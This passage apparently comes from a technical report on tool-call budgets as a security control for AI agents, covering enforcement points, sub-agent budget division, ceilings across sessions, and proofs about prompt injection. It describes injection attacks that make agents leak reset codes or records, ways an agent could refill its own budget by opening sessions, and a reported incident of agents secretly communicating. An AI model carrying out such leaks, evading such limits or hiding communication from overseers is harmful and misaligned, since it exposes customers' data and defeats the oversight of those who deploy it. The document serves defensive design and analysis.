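MasuGate's speed relative to a single lock around everything depended on how long each action took. With 32 clients, 16 separate budgets and almost instant actions, MasuGate ran at 87% of the single lock's speed. When each action took 10 milliseconds, it handled 86 actions a second, compared with 53 for the single lock, because actions under different budgets didn't have to wait for each other.

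A second test simulated purchasing agents that had to respect a daily cost limit, a team budget and the available stock. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of controls for AI agents, checks and updates its own cost counter in one step, and the daily cost limit held in all five runs. But the toolkit checked the team budget and stock before the purchase took place, and about 13 of its 72 completed purchases relied on figures that had since changed. The same was true of 41 of 108 purchases with Omnigent, another set of agent controls. MasuGate completed about 71 purchases, all valid. The workload was scripted and used no language model, so the test shows how the controls behave under contention but not how often real agents would cause it.

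A tool-call budget avoids most of this difficulty because it counts attempts, which the enforcement point controls, so nothing has to stay locked while the tool runs. A limit on money actually spent is harder to enforce because many outside services cannot take part in a database transaction. For those services, Peng and Wu suggest reserving the amount, making the call with an idempotency key, and then settling the account, but they have not yet built or tested this procedure.

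### Which rules a counter can enforce

The enforcement point can only allow or refuse a call before it happens, which limits the rules it can enforce. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that it can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes definite at some call. The rule "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" doesn't meet this condition, because the confirmation could always still come. A budget of B calls does, because the violation happens at call B + 1, which the enforcement point can refuse.

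The gate also needs to evaluate the rule correctly. This is easy for a number and hard for a question of meaning, where catching more harmful requests can mean blocking more harmless ones. A counter doesn't have this trade-off. Ray tested 23 language models and dedicated filters on telling harmful requests from harmless ones. When Gemma-2-9B, one of the models, was tuned to miss at most 10% of the harmful requests, it blocked 78% of the harmless ones. Ray had only 35 harmful examples for tuning, so a larger set might allow a better setting.

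Owners may also want to check a set of rules before using it. A basic check is whether a rule can ever refuse anything, because a rule that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that software can always answer this question for a class of rules that includes budgets. In this class, each key, such as a session and tool pair, has its own counters that only rise, and the rules compare each counter only with fixed numbers.

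Two features make the analysis possible. Once a counter passes its cap, its exact value no longer matters, so a budget of 25 needs only 27 cases, one for each value from 0 to 25 and one for anything higher. And because the keys do not affect each other, the software can examine one session and tool on its own, even if the company runs thousands. The problem is in PSPACE, so the memory required grows moderately with the size of the rules, but the analysis may still take very long in the worst case.

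More general counters can make it impossible to decide in advance whether a rule will ever refuse a call. Two counters that can rise, fall and be compared with zero are enough to imitate any computer program, and no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Even counters that only rise can cause the same problem if the rules compare them with each other, as in "send no more emails than the number of tickets read". The enforcement point could still apply such a rule to each call, but the owner would have no guarantee that software can check the rule in advance.

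A budget that returns units after failed calls is also outside Ray's class, because its counter can decrease. It may still be possible to analyse, since a counter that always stays between 0 and 25 has only 26 values, and software can go through them all.

AWS accepted a similar loss in Dogwood, its extension of Cedar for rules about an agent's earlier actions. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS made Dogwood a separate language because the tools that automatically analyse Cedar rules do not work on conditions about the past. Checking a call can also take longer as the log of past events grows, whereas a budget needs only the current count. InfoQ adds that a rule may look correct for sequential calls but fail when an agent makes them in parallel.

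### Limits in existing designs

Current designs differ in what one limit covers, what it counts and what happens when a call would exceed it.

| Design | What one limit covers | What it limits | Default at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit, `max_tool_calls` | All tools together | Calls | Nothing, unless the application stops the agent |
| Omnigent, cost policies | One session, or one user per day | Money | Refuses or asks a person |
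| AgentCap | One permission token for one action | Calls | Refuses |
| OBPE, released version | One response | Records | Returns no more than the cap |
| AWS Dogwood | Recorded events of one session | Whatever the rule specifies | Refuses unless a rule permits the call |
| Sapien | One task | Order and inputs of calls | Refuses and tells the agent |

The Microsoft setting, which looks most like a budget, is only a number in a configuration file. Microsoft's *Chapter 3*, a tutorial for the toolkit, warns that the policy software "does not enforce this limit automatically". The developer has to write the code that counts calls and stops the agent. The tutorial's sample code keeps the count in an ordinary program variable. That suits a demonstration, but the count would reset to zero if the program restarted.

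A single call limit shared by all tools also allows larger losses than separate limits. The support agent's separate budgets for lookups and ticket searches limit the loss to 225 records. With a shared limit of 35 calls, an attacker could use every call for a ticket search and collect 700 records.

In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AgentCap system, the agent requests a signed token before it uses a tool. The token specifies the agent, the session, the permitted action, an expiry time and the number of calls allowed. In their banking example, a token for sending money allows one call and expires after 30 seconds. The agent cannot raise the number without invalidating the signature, and the gateway tracks how many calls remain. An agent that passes a token to another agent can lower the token's call budget but not raise it.

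The system runs seven checks before it issues a token, and none of them limits how many tokens a session may obtain. An agent that has used up one token can therefore get another as long as it passes the checks, so the call limit on each token does not limit the session's total. To limit the total, an owner would need a separate counter for tokens or for calls across tokens. AgentCap does lower the agent's trust score after each refusal, and under the default settings the agent loses the right to change data after the second refusal and all its permissions after the third.

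A call budget on its own limits the number of harmful calls but does not detect them. In one AgentCap test scenario, the full system blocked all three malicious calls, while a version with only expiry times and call budgets let eight calls through before the budget ran out.

OBPE limits the other factor in the bound, the yield per call (y). It cuts each response to a maximum number of records, even if the database ignores the limit in the query. If several caps apply, OBPE uses the lowest. This cap provides the firm value of y that a call budget needs. The released version cannot apply cumulative limits. *If Agents Were Angels* describes a production version that can, but reports no results from it.

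Dogwood can use events from the whole session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the service that applies the rules records each session's events and checks the conditions on every request, so developers do not have to track events in the agent's code. In one AWS example, an agent may transfer money to an account only if it has looked up that account within the past hour. Dogwood can also total events over a period of time. As with a rate limit, the total falls as old events drop out of the period, so a fixed budget needs a period at least as long as the session.

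*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controls the order of calls. Before the agent starts, a language model that reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions writes a pattern of permitted calls. The pattern "read the inbox, then send an email" allows one of each, so it works as a very tight budget. A pattern may also allow a step to repeat without limit, and a call budget could cap those repeats. Even with the agent fully under an attacker's control, the patterns ruled out 93 to 95% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, and 62 to 85% in Toolathlon, which has longer tasks.

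## Which runs share one budget: sub-agents, restarts and long sessions

A budget of 25 lookups limits the support agent to 25 records per session, but the company opens a new session for every ticket. If the agent handles 20 tickets a day and an attacker controls every session, the attacker can copy 20 × 25 = 500 records a day. At that rate, the attacker can copy the whole table of 40,000 records in 80 days without any session exceeding its budget.

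A second ceiling, on the combined lookups of all sessions that use the same credential, slows this down. If it allows 100 lookups a day, copying the table takes 400 days. The ceiling can be well below 500 because legitimate sessions rarely use their full budget. Twenty ordinary tickets, at four lookups each, need only 80.

The daily ceiling renews every night, so it is a slow rate limit. It gives the company more time to notice the theft but doesn't cap the total loss. WorkOS took five days to notice its intruder. Over that period, the ceiling would reduce the number of records that could be stolen through the support agent from 2,500 to 500.

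### Ceilings in layers

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate limits for each cycle of an agent's loop, each task and each day. AWS wants to catch runaway costs, but the same layers work against theft. For the support agent's lookups they might look like this, if the company runs four support desks and each has its own credential:

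| Ceiling | Lookups | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn (the work on one message) | 10 | A burst set off by a single message | The same burst after the next message |
| One session | 25 | Theft spread over many messages | Theft spread over many sessions |
| One credential, per day | 100 | Theft spread over many sessions | Theft through several credentials |
| Whole deployment, per day | 300 | Theft through several credentials | Theft that continues for months |

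A call must fit under all four ceilings. The enforcement point raises either all four counters or none, in a single atomic step, as it does with one counter.

*Isolated but Exposed* reports that agent frameworks typically allow 5 to 20 tool calls per user query. A per-query limit does not cap the total for a session, since an agent allowed 20 calls per query can make 1,000 over 50 queries. In the paper's simulations, an attacker who controlled one of the tools obtained 47% of the records in an agent's memory after users had triggered that tool 20 times. If the agent saves notes for later use, a compromise can also outlast the session. The next session then starts with a compromised agent and a full budget, so only a limit that spans sessions caps the total.

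LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, lets developers limit tool calls in a single run and across a whole conversation, which may include many runs. Neither limit applies unless the developer sets it.

A spending cap set on a deployment may limit each session separately rather than the deployment's total. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, the platform copies a deployment's cap to each session it starts, so with a cap of $20, twenty sessions can spend $400. When an owner sets budgets at several layers, some may not apply. LiteLLM, a gateway for calls to language models, lets owners set budgets for teams, people and access keys. But if a key belongs to a team, the budget of the person who owns it doesn't apply, according to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*. None of these budgets works if the owner runs the gateway without a database. An owner should therefore test the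 budget at each layer by deliberately exceeding it.

What a ceiling counts by also matters. A ceiling per customer does not stop someone who writes from many addresses, but a ceiling on the agent's credential covers them all. Yuan and colleagues recommended a single ledger for each private document. The equivalent here would be a daily ceiling on the customer table, shared by every role that can read it.

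Shared ceilings make it easier for an attacker to block legitimate work. Four compromised sessions that make 25 lookups each use up the credential's limit of 100, and the desk can't look up anyone else that day. The company should notice before then, because the first of the four pauses when it attempts a 26th lookup.

### Who may open a session

A session budget doesn't limit an agent's total calls if the agent can freely start new sessions. In LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*, the caller sends a session identifier with each request, and the gateway counts model calls under that identifier. The gateway can refuse requests that have no identifier, but the count restarts at zero when the caller sends a new one. The platform that launches the agent should therefore choose the identifier, just as it chooses the role.

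The same applies to the user's identity. In LiteLLM's example, several teams share a finance agent that has its own identity. The agent copies the verified user's name onto each model request so that the gateway charges the right budget. This is safe only if ordinary code, not the model, does the copying.

Developers can no longer rely on the connection between agent and tool to identify the session. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections, removed sessions in July 2026. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that session identifiers were previously optional and that the protocol now has none. The project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) presents the change as a simplification, because a tool server no longer needs a shared session store and can distribute requests among several machines in turn.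 A call budget still needs a shared store, since two calls from one run may now reach different machines.

Restarts can also reset a budget. Docker's *Budget* describes spending caps that last for a whole session, but a server restart sets the counts back to zero even when the agent resumes a stored conversation. LiteLLM's session counts expire after an hour by default, so an agent with a cap of 25 could make about 200 model calls in an eight-hour session. An agent that resumes after a crash or a long pause should keep its old count.

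An agent may also have a tool that opens sessions indirectly. If the support agent can create tickets and each ticket starts a session, it can give itself another 25 lookups by writing a ticket. The platform should record which session created the ticket and count the new session's calls against that session's budget. Scheduled tasks and messages to other agents need the same treatment.

Outsiders open sessions too, since anyone can email a support desk. At 25 records per session, 1,600 emails would be enough to copy the table. The company can limit how many sessions one sender opens in a day, but senders can change addresses, so it still needs the ceiling on the credential.

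### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Suppose the support agent has a budget of 25 lookups and starts four sub-agents to investigate a complicated ticket. If each sub-agent receives its own budget of 25, the run can make 125 lookups. If each sub-agent then starts four more, the run has 21 agents (1 + 4 + 16) and can make 525 lookups. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had secretly communicated with one another in a July incident at OpenAI. With 25 lookups each, that many agents could read 30,000 records.

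The total stays fixed if sub-agents draw on what their parent has left. The rule for every agent is

**own calls + budgets given to sub-agents ≤ own budget.**

An agent without sub-agents uses no more than its budget. If each sub-agent and everything it starts stay within that sub-agent's budget, the rule keeps the parent and everything it starts within the parent's budget. Repeating this step up to the first agent shows that its budget limits the whole tree. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves the result this way and checks a planned tree before any agent runs. Retries draw on the same budget, so they cannot raise the total.

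The parent can divide its remaining 20 lookups in several ways. Suppose the first sub-agent needs 8 lookups and the other three need 2 each, 14 in all.

| Method | Does the honest work finish? | Most that the first sub-agent can take if compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split, 5 each | No, one stops at 5 with 9 lookups unused elsewhere | 5 |
| Shared pool of 20 | Yes, with 6 left over | 20 |
| 4 each, 4 in reserve, unused lookups returned | Yes, the first uses its own 4 and the reserve | 14 |

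An equal split contains a compromised sub-agent best but wastes lookups. A shared pool wastes none, but one compromised sub-agent can leave the others with nothing. With a reserve, the other three always get their 2 lookups, and the first has to wait for them to return unused lookups only if it needs more than 8.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a scheme of the third kind. It suggests keeping a reserve of 10 to 15% and dividing the rest equally, in proportion to the difficulty of each part, or by negotiation. If sub-agents request their own shares, the coordinator should cap the requests, because a compromised sub-agent will ask for the whole budget.

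Ye and Tan tested their scheme on 50 research topics, with three agents that in turn gathered material, analysed it and wrote a report. The agents' shares never added up to more than the parent's budget. But one agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the software stopped it, because a model's token use is known only after it has replied. A tool-call budget avoids this overshoot because the enforcement point counts each call before forwarding it.

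Programming mistakes can still duplicate a budget. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 110 reports and requests about overspending from 21 open-source agent projects. Of the 110, 11 concern budgets that multiplied or leaked when agents delegated work. Khan searched for such failures, so the collection doesn't show how common they are. In a test with several sub-agents, a shared counter without proper locking exceeded its limit in all 30 runs, while a locked one never did. Khan also wrote a version in the programming language Rust that won't compile if the code copies a budget or keeps using it after handing it on. This catches the mistake before the program runs, but only within a single program.

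### When messages get lost

Sub-agents often run on different machines, where replies can get lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how a refund after a lost reply can break a budget that the coordinator divided correctly. For example, a coordinator that is allowed two payments might allot one each to workers A and B. B pays. A sends its payment request, but the reply is lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and moves A's allowance to B, which pays again. A's original payment then goes through, and the workers have made three payments when only two were allowed.

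Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep the unit charged until the receiving system proves that the payment didn't happen. If no proof arrives, the unit is lost. By the same principle, a parent may reclaim a silent sub-agent's unused lookups only after the enforcement point has blocked further calls from that sub-agent.

They also prove that when a network failure cuts a system in two, both sides can safely keep working only if each already holds its own share of the budget. Neither side can track what the other has used, so if both may use the last unit in a shared pool, both might, and the total goes over. An owner who wants sub-agents to keep working through such failures must therefore accept some of the waste that comes from splitting the budget. For a support desk, a pool that stops during an outage is probably fine.

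A sub-agent may also work for two parents, such as a reviewer that combines the results of two other agents. If both parents drew on the same 20 lookups, the reviewer has at most 20 to use, not 40. Zhu and Wang's protocol tracks where each unit of budget came from to avoid counting it twice. They tested it with software that explores possible sequences of events and with two processes they deliberately crashed, but not in a live deployment.

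### One count across processes and keys

Sharing a budget requires the enforcement point to know which calls belong to the same run. Microsoft built TokenOps, a system for controlling agent spending, to address this problem and described it in August 2026. Most gateways count spending by access key, but a single run may use several keys, AI providers and processes. TokenOps gives each run an identifier, passes it along with the work, and counts every call against one budget in a shared ledger.

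The team's first version had the flaw the ledger is meant to prevent. A research agent searched the web and passed its findings to a second agent, which summarised them in a separate process. Both had the same run identifier and a $2 cap, but each process kept its own count from zero, so together they could spend $4. The system had passed every test because each local check was correct. After the team moved the count to the shared ledger, the second agent started with whatever budget the first had left.

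In 27 trials, TokenOps reduced the average cost of a run from $0.068 with no control to $0.014. The trials measured wasted spending and did not involve an attacker. By default, each process saves time by checking a local copy of the count and updating the shared ledger just after the call, so agents working at the same moment can overshoot the budget. A security limit needs the strict setting, which reads the ledger before every call but adds a trip across the network.

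The identifier must also reach every sub-agent. If a sub-agent makes calls without it, the enforcement point can't match them to a budget and should refuse them.

### Agents that run for days

A budget that suits a chat doesn't suit a long job. Suppose an agent has to check the addresses of 3,000 customers over three days. A budget of 25 lookups would stop it almost at once, while a budget of 3,000 would put all those records at risk from the start.

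The owner can divide the job into stages and have a person renew the budget between them. If the job needs T lookups and each stage allows S, a compromised agent can take at most S records before someone checks, and the person must approve T/S − 1 renewals.

| Lookups per stage | Records at risk before the next checkpoint | Renewals | Time at 10 minutes per renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | none |
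| 250 | 250 | 11 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 50 | 50 | 59 | 9 hours 50 minutes |

Stages of 250 seem reasonable for this job, since the smaller ones would take up more than a working day of someone's time. If the reviewer approves every renewal of a compromised run, the loss can still reach 3,000, so how much the checkpoints help depends on what the reviewer sees (see "What happens when a budget runs out"). Automatic renewal every few hours would need no reviewer, but it would again be a rate limit.

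Stages can also have different tools. The address agent might get 250 lookups and no emails while it checks records, then one email and no lookups for its final report. This prevents it from emailing data as it reads. It could still put earlier records into the final email, so the owner might start the last stage with a new agent that receives only a reviewed summary.

The agent must not decide when a stage is over, or it could refill its own budget by declaring the work done. A person or an outside program should check for a result, such as a file with 250 corrected addresses. Unused lookups should expire at the end of each stage. If they carried over, an agent that made few lookups for several stages could build up a large allowance and use it all before the next checkpoint.

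Long jobs also run through nights and weekends, when nobody may be available to renew a budget. In Anthropic's system, a session that reaches its spending cap pauses with its history and files intact, and resumes when someone changes or removes the cap. The new cap must be higher than what the session has already spent, because the count never returns to zero. Tool-call budgets can work the same way. Raising the address agent's total from 250 to 500 allows the next stage's lookups and keeps a running count for the whole job.

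## What caps stop and what they leave open

A budget limits only the number of calls, however an owner divides it among sessions, sub-agents or stages. An attacker who steers the agent decides what those calls contain. The bound of B × y counts all records equally, but 25 lookups can return the records of the 25 customers an attacker most wants, and a single email can leak a password.

### A test for what an injection adds

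*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves which leaks budgets and other controls can prevent. The proofs concern agents that commit to a plan before they read anything from outsiders. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a list of steps, and the language model does the steps that need it, such as summarising an email. Every tool call passes through a monitor, which earlier sections call the enforcement point.

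Useful agents disclose some data on purpose, so a test that forbade all disclosure would reject them. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The agent is "relatively secure" if an injection causes it to leak nothing beyond what the reference agent leaks.

Under the exact definition, an agent leaks a pair of secrets if the attacker can send it the same content whichever secret it holds and see different results. The agent passes the test if the reference agent also leaks every such pair, though the attacker may need to send the reference agent different content.

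Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker emails the instruction "send your calendar" without asking for a meeting, and the agent obeys. The agent still passes, because the attacker could have got the same calendar by asking for a meeting. If the agent also holds a private reset code and follows an instruction in the email to include it, the agent fails, because no genuine request would have produced the code.

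The test checks which secrets an attacker can tell apart, not how much one session gives away. In Dongol's example, an agent reads a guess from an outsider and replies whether it is right. The outsider can tell any two possible secrets apart by guessing one of them, so the agent passes even if an injection makes it send the whole secret. This agent fails a stricter version of the test, in which the reference agent's input cannot depend on the secret. A budget instead limits the amount given away, regardless of content.

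### One permitted email

Two of Dongol's examples give the agent a budget of one email.

In Budget Race, the agent has a budget of one email. It reads Alice's calendar and a reset code, then an outsider's email. Its plan is to reply with the calendar if the email asks for a meeting. The email does ask for one, but it also tells the agent to include the reset code. The model follows that instruction before sending the planned reply. The injected call sends the code and uses up the budget, so the monitor refuses the planned reply. The budget limits the agent to one email but doesn't stop that email from giving the attacker the reset code.

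In Budget First, the plan sends the calendar before the agent reads the outsider's email. This uses up the session's email budget, so the monitor refuses any email that an injection then tries to send. Dongol proves that this holds whatever the injected email contains. The proof doesn't cover other tools. The attacker in this example can also see requests to the inbox, so an injected inbox request containing a secret would still leak it.

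A budget therefore limits how many calls an agent makes, not which ones, so an injected call can take the place of a planned one. Reducing the support agent's budget from four emails to one would not help against an attacker who needs only one. The budget prevents this attack only if no emails are left when untrusted text arrives. That can work for an agent that sends a morning report and then sorts the replies, but a support agent has to read a ticket before it can answer.

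### Withdrawing tools after an untrusted read

A more general solution is what Dongol calls a fence. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. By the fence theorem, such an agent is relatively secure regardless of its plan or what the untrusted content contains.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. They behave identically until the model obeys an injection and makes a call that the reference agent doesn't make. The monitor refuses the call, and the attacker sees nothing. The reference agent waits during that step, and then both continue with the plan. An outsider therefore sees the same messages from both, so the real agent leaks nothing that the reference agent doesn't.

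Tools that can send data out must be restricted by the time the agent first reads untrusted content. If the agent reads an email and then a secret before losing its email tool, an injected call can send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. Withdrawing the tool after the email but before the secret is still too late, because the agent may have private data in memory from an earlier session.

The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

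- Each injection is a single tool call. An injected program could instead change a value that the plan later sends. A fence stops this only if the program runs in a sandbox that discards its changes.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's answers.
- Every call and every untrusted read passes through the monitor, and the attacker cannot see refusals.
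- The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The theorem also doesn't count a difference in the number of messages as a leak.
- Nothing the user or a trusted source sends gives the tools back. An agent that handles one request after another needs them again, and a related result allows this if each request starts a fresh session that clears everything the model has retained.

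Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan to compare with. The support agent in earlier sections is one of these, so the theorem supports the idea of a fence for it but doesn't guarantee the result. The framework also excludes tools whose reply depends on the request, such as an attacker-run search engine. Within these limits, the proofs are reliable because Isabelle, a proof-checking program, verified every one.

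A fence can also prevent useful work. An agent that loses its email tool when it reads a ticket cannot answer the customer. Dongol's test doesn't measure this loss because the reference agent loses the same tool, so even a monitor that refused every call would pass.

### Tests against runaway costs

Researchers have tested caps mainly against attacks that run up a bill, where much of the harm comes from the number of calls. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, calls the underlying weakness "unbounded consumption". The weakness rose from tenth to sixth place in OWASP's 2026 list for applications built on language models, according to the security news site SC Media.

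As with data theft, a limit on each step does not cap the total number of tokens used. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious tool on six language models, capping each reply at 16,384 tokens. The tool induced the agents to call it repeatedly, and the cap applied separately to each reply. On one set of tasks, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct averaged 81,830 tokens per request, about five times the cap, compared with 260 with a harmless tool. In 96% of requests the attack worked and the user still got a correct result, so few users would have noticed a problem.

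Limiting the number of replies as well would cap the total, just as B × y caps records, but the attacker could still use everything below the cap.

*Persistent Billable State* replays recordings of 41 attacks under its strict, moderate and relaxed settings, which allow 10, 15 and 30 calls in total. The defences stopped all 41 under every setting.

Little of this can be credited to the call limits, because three other controls were also active: a limit on the amount of text the model processed, a monitor for sudden growth in that text, and a spending cap. The growth monitor acted first in 40 of the 41 attacks, and the text limit acted first in the other. When the team switched off the growth monitor in a separate test, the remaining controls still stopped all six types of attack, but five of the six ran for two to four more turns and got between 4 and 15 times as much through.

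Call limits matter more against slow attacks. The team wrote seven attack sequences for the moderate setting, four of them designed to avoid sudden growth and reach the limits on tool use instead. Controls stopped all seven before any cost more than about 11 cents. The sequences were scripted, and neither they nor the recordings could adapt when a defence blocked them. In 25 live sessions, the defences stopped 23 attacks, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

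A simulation by the security company Forcepoint found a larger difference but is weaker evidence. SC Media reports that a research agent without limits made 500 tool calls, at a simulated cost of $10, when it read a source that kept suggesting related topics. A second agent made one call, for two cents. It had a call budget, a limit on how deeply it could pursue subtopics, and an automatic stop for runs that branched out too much, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered.

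Forcepoint chose the two-cent price per call, and 500 was the maximum set for the demonstration. The company had not seen this kind of attack in practice. An agent that stops after one call has probably not done much research either, so the demonstration does not measure how well a cap preserves useful work.

### How early agents disclose secrets

A cap limits losses that build up over many calls, but it may take effect too late to protect a secret that a single call can disclose. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) measured when teams of agents disclosed protected information during 20-turn conversations. The study ran 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law twice each, changing the value of one protected fact, such as a diagnosis or an account number, between runs. Of the 970 runs, 311 disclosed the fact in a message, an answer, a log or a file.

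| Turns | Runs that first disclosed the fact | Share of the 311 reached by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 6% |
| 2–3 | 188 | 67% |
| 4–5 | 16 | 72% |
| 6–10 | 19 | 78% |
| 11–20 | 69 | 100% |

A cap that ended every conversation after turn 10 would have prevented only 69 of the 311 disclosures, and even a cap at turn 3 would have missed two-thirds of them. Stopping early still had some value, because disclosures continued up to turn 20. The pattern was similar for tool inputs and shared memory, where 55 of 86 first disclosures came between turns 1 and 3.

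These agents were not compromised, and they disclosed the information during ordinary work. The timing also depends on the script. Agents disclosed the fact in 26% of turns that asked them to confirm a detail but in less than 3% of other turns, so a script that asked for confirmation later might have produced later disclosures. One turn can include several tool calls or none, so the figures cannot be converted into a call budget. An attacker could also act sooner or later than these agents did.

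If a single disclosure would do serious harm, the owner should not give the agent access to the information. For example, a support agent may need a customer's address but not their full card number, so the lookup tool can leave the card number out.

### The price in lost work

Limits that stop attacks can also stop legitimate work. In one test, the moderate setting in *Persistent Billable State* interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks, each of which needed 8 to 12 steps. The tasks stopped at the sixth turn because the setting allowed only five consecutive tool-call turns, not because they reached its limit of 15 total calls.

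The team then applied the limit on consecutive turns only when the model's text was also growing abnormally. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 tasks, and the defences still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. A separate 10-cent spending cap, which the team had not changed, ended seven of the tasks.

Another test ran one model on 24 tasks with only spending caps. With a fixed cap of 10 cents, the agent completed 13 tasks. When the cap could rise to 13 and then 16 cents as the agent made progress, the agent completed 22 tasks, and the average cost rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents. A program outside the model checked the progress.

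*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of spending limits in a simulated payment system. Agents paid for each request to a data service, up to $10 per request and $100 per day. Across six tests, the limits reduced spending by 27.3%, and the success rate under them averaged 52.8%.

| Test | Success without limits | Success with limits | Spending without limits | Spending with limits |
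|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal requests | 100% | 50% | $200 | $100 |
| Overspending | 100% | 67% | $150 | $100 |
| Reused payment token | 0% | 0% | $100 | $100 |
| Forged payment token | 0% | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Token close to expiry | 100% | 100% | $50 | $50 |
| Repeated payment request | 100% | 100% | $50 | $50 |
| Average success or total spending | 66.7% | 52.8% | $550 | $400 |

The 52.8% that Uddin and colleagues describe as the success rate for legitimate requests is the average of all six tests, including two attacks that the system should block. The success rate for normal requests, which is more informative, fell from 100% to 50%. Of the $150 saved, $100 came from refusing normal requests and the rest from the overspending test. The limits did not reduce spending in either attack test.

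The requests in the normal test would have cost $200 a day, but the limit was $100, so half of them had to fail. The test shows what happens when an owner sets a limit well below honest demand, but not how a well-chosen limit would affect honest use.

### Using up a budget on purpose

An attacker may want the agent to stop, and a cap provides a way to make that happen. In Budget Race, Alice lost her planned reply as well as her reset code because of the injected email. *Persistent Billable State* describes the same problem with money. A cap limits how much an attack on costs can add to the bill, but the attack can then use up the money before the legitimate task is finished.

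For the support agent, an email that causes 25 pointless lookups ends the session. If the attacker opened the ticket, only their own ticket is affected. The damage is greater when the session also serves other people. The agent that checks 3,000 addresses could follow an instruction in one customer's record and waste the lookups meant for the next 200. Shared daily ceilings spread the problem to other sessions, as described earlier.

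Someone also has to review each session that exhausts its budget. At ten minutes per review, 50 emails that each exhaust a budget would take a colleague more than eight hours. Limiting how many sessions one sender can open helps with this too.

The owner can also reserve part of a budget for essential steps. The support agent might be allowed four emails, with one reserved for a reply to the customer who opened the ticket. An injection that sends mail elsewhere could then use only three. But the reserve would not have saved Alice's reply in Budget Race, because the injected email went to the same person as the planned one.

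### Controls that cover the gaps

Each gap that a call budget leaves needs a different partner control.

| What a call budget leaves open | Partner control | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One call returns too much data | A limit on records and fields per call | The attacker still chooses which records to request |
| A permitted call sends data to the attacker | A list of permitted destinations | The attacker may be on the list, or may learn something from whether a call occurs |
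| An injected call takes the place of a planned one | Withdrawal of sending tools after the first untrusted read | The agent cannot reply in the same session |

The first control sets y in B × y. It also helps protect secrets that a single call could expose, because the tool can leave out the most sensitive fields.

A destination list stops the agent from sending data to an unknown address, but Dongol shows that the agent can still leak a little information through permitted requests. Suppose an agent may fetch only one web page, a newsletter. An injection tells it to fetch the newsletter if a secret has a certain value and a forbidden page otherwise. The permitted request doesn't contain the secret, but an attacker who can see whether the agent made it learns whether the secret has that value.

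A call budget keeps this leak small. If an agent can make at most 25 identical requests and the attacker sees only how many it made, there are 26 possible outcomes, from 0 to 25, which convey at most log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits of information. A random six-digit code contains about 20 bits, so one session isn't enough to reveal it, but five could be, which is why the ceiling across sessions matters here too. One session can reveal more if the attacker can also see when each request occurs.

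Withdrawing the sending tools protects against the widest range of injections but is the hardest of the three to fit into a support desk. One way to do it is to split the work between two sessions. The first reads the ticket and has no tool that can send data out. It fills in a form with fixed fields, such as a customer number and a type of problem chosen from a list. The second session receives the form but not the ticket, looks up the customer and sends the reply.

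Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure under any plan and monitor if the text it receives can never act as an instruction. Dongol suggests a fixed format as one way to achieve this. The format has to be strict, because a free-text field for "other details" would let the attacker's instructions through.

A compromised first session can still enter another customer's number in the form, and the second session would then send that customer's details to the attacker. Ordinary software should therefore check that the number belongs to the person who opened the ticket. The second session needs only one lookup and one email for a simple ticket, so its budget can be very small.

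For tickets that don't fit the form, the owner can have a person approve the reply before it goes out, but the approval has to cover the exact message, as Dongol's examples show (see "What happens when a budget runs out").

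## Choosing budgets for different roles

A budget must be large enough for legitimate work and small enough that the company could bear the loss if an attacker used all of it. The owner can estimate both limits for each tool in a role and choose a number between them.

### From tolerable loss to a number

The owner starts by listing every tool the role can call, noting how much each call yields and whether anyone can undo its effects. A colleague can delete a draft or correct an address, but nobody can recall an email that a stranger has read. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests assessing an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. For an agent that reads y records per call under a budget of B calls, that is B × y records read.

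Suppose the owner could tolerate the loss of L records in one session. The harm ceiling is the largest budget that keeps the loss within that limit:

**harm ceiling = L / y, rounded down.**

The work floor is the smallest budget that lets almost all legitimate sessions finish. The owner calculates it as a high percentile of the number of calls per session in past sessions. For example, if the 99.5th percentile is 15, then 99.5% of sessions used 15 calls or fewer.

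Choosing L is a business judgement. The company with the support agent might set L at 50 because it could phone and help that many customers in a day. Each lookup returns one record, so the harm ceiling for lookups is 50. If the work floor is 15, any budget from 15 to 50 is possible. The budget of 25 used so far allows for unusually complicated tickets and leaves half of the tolerable loss for other tools.

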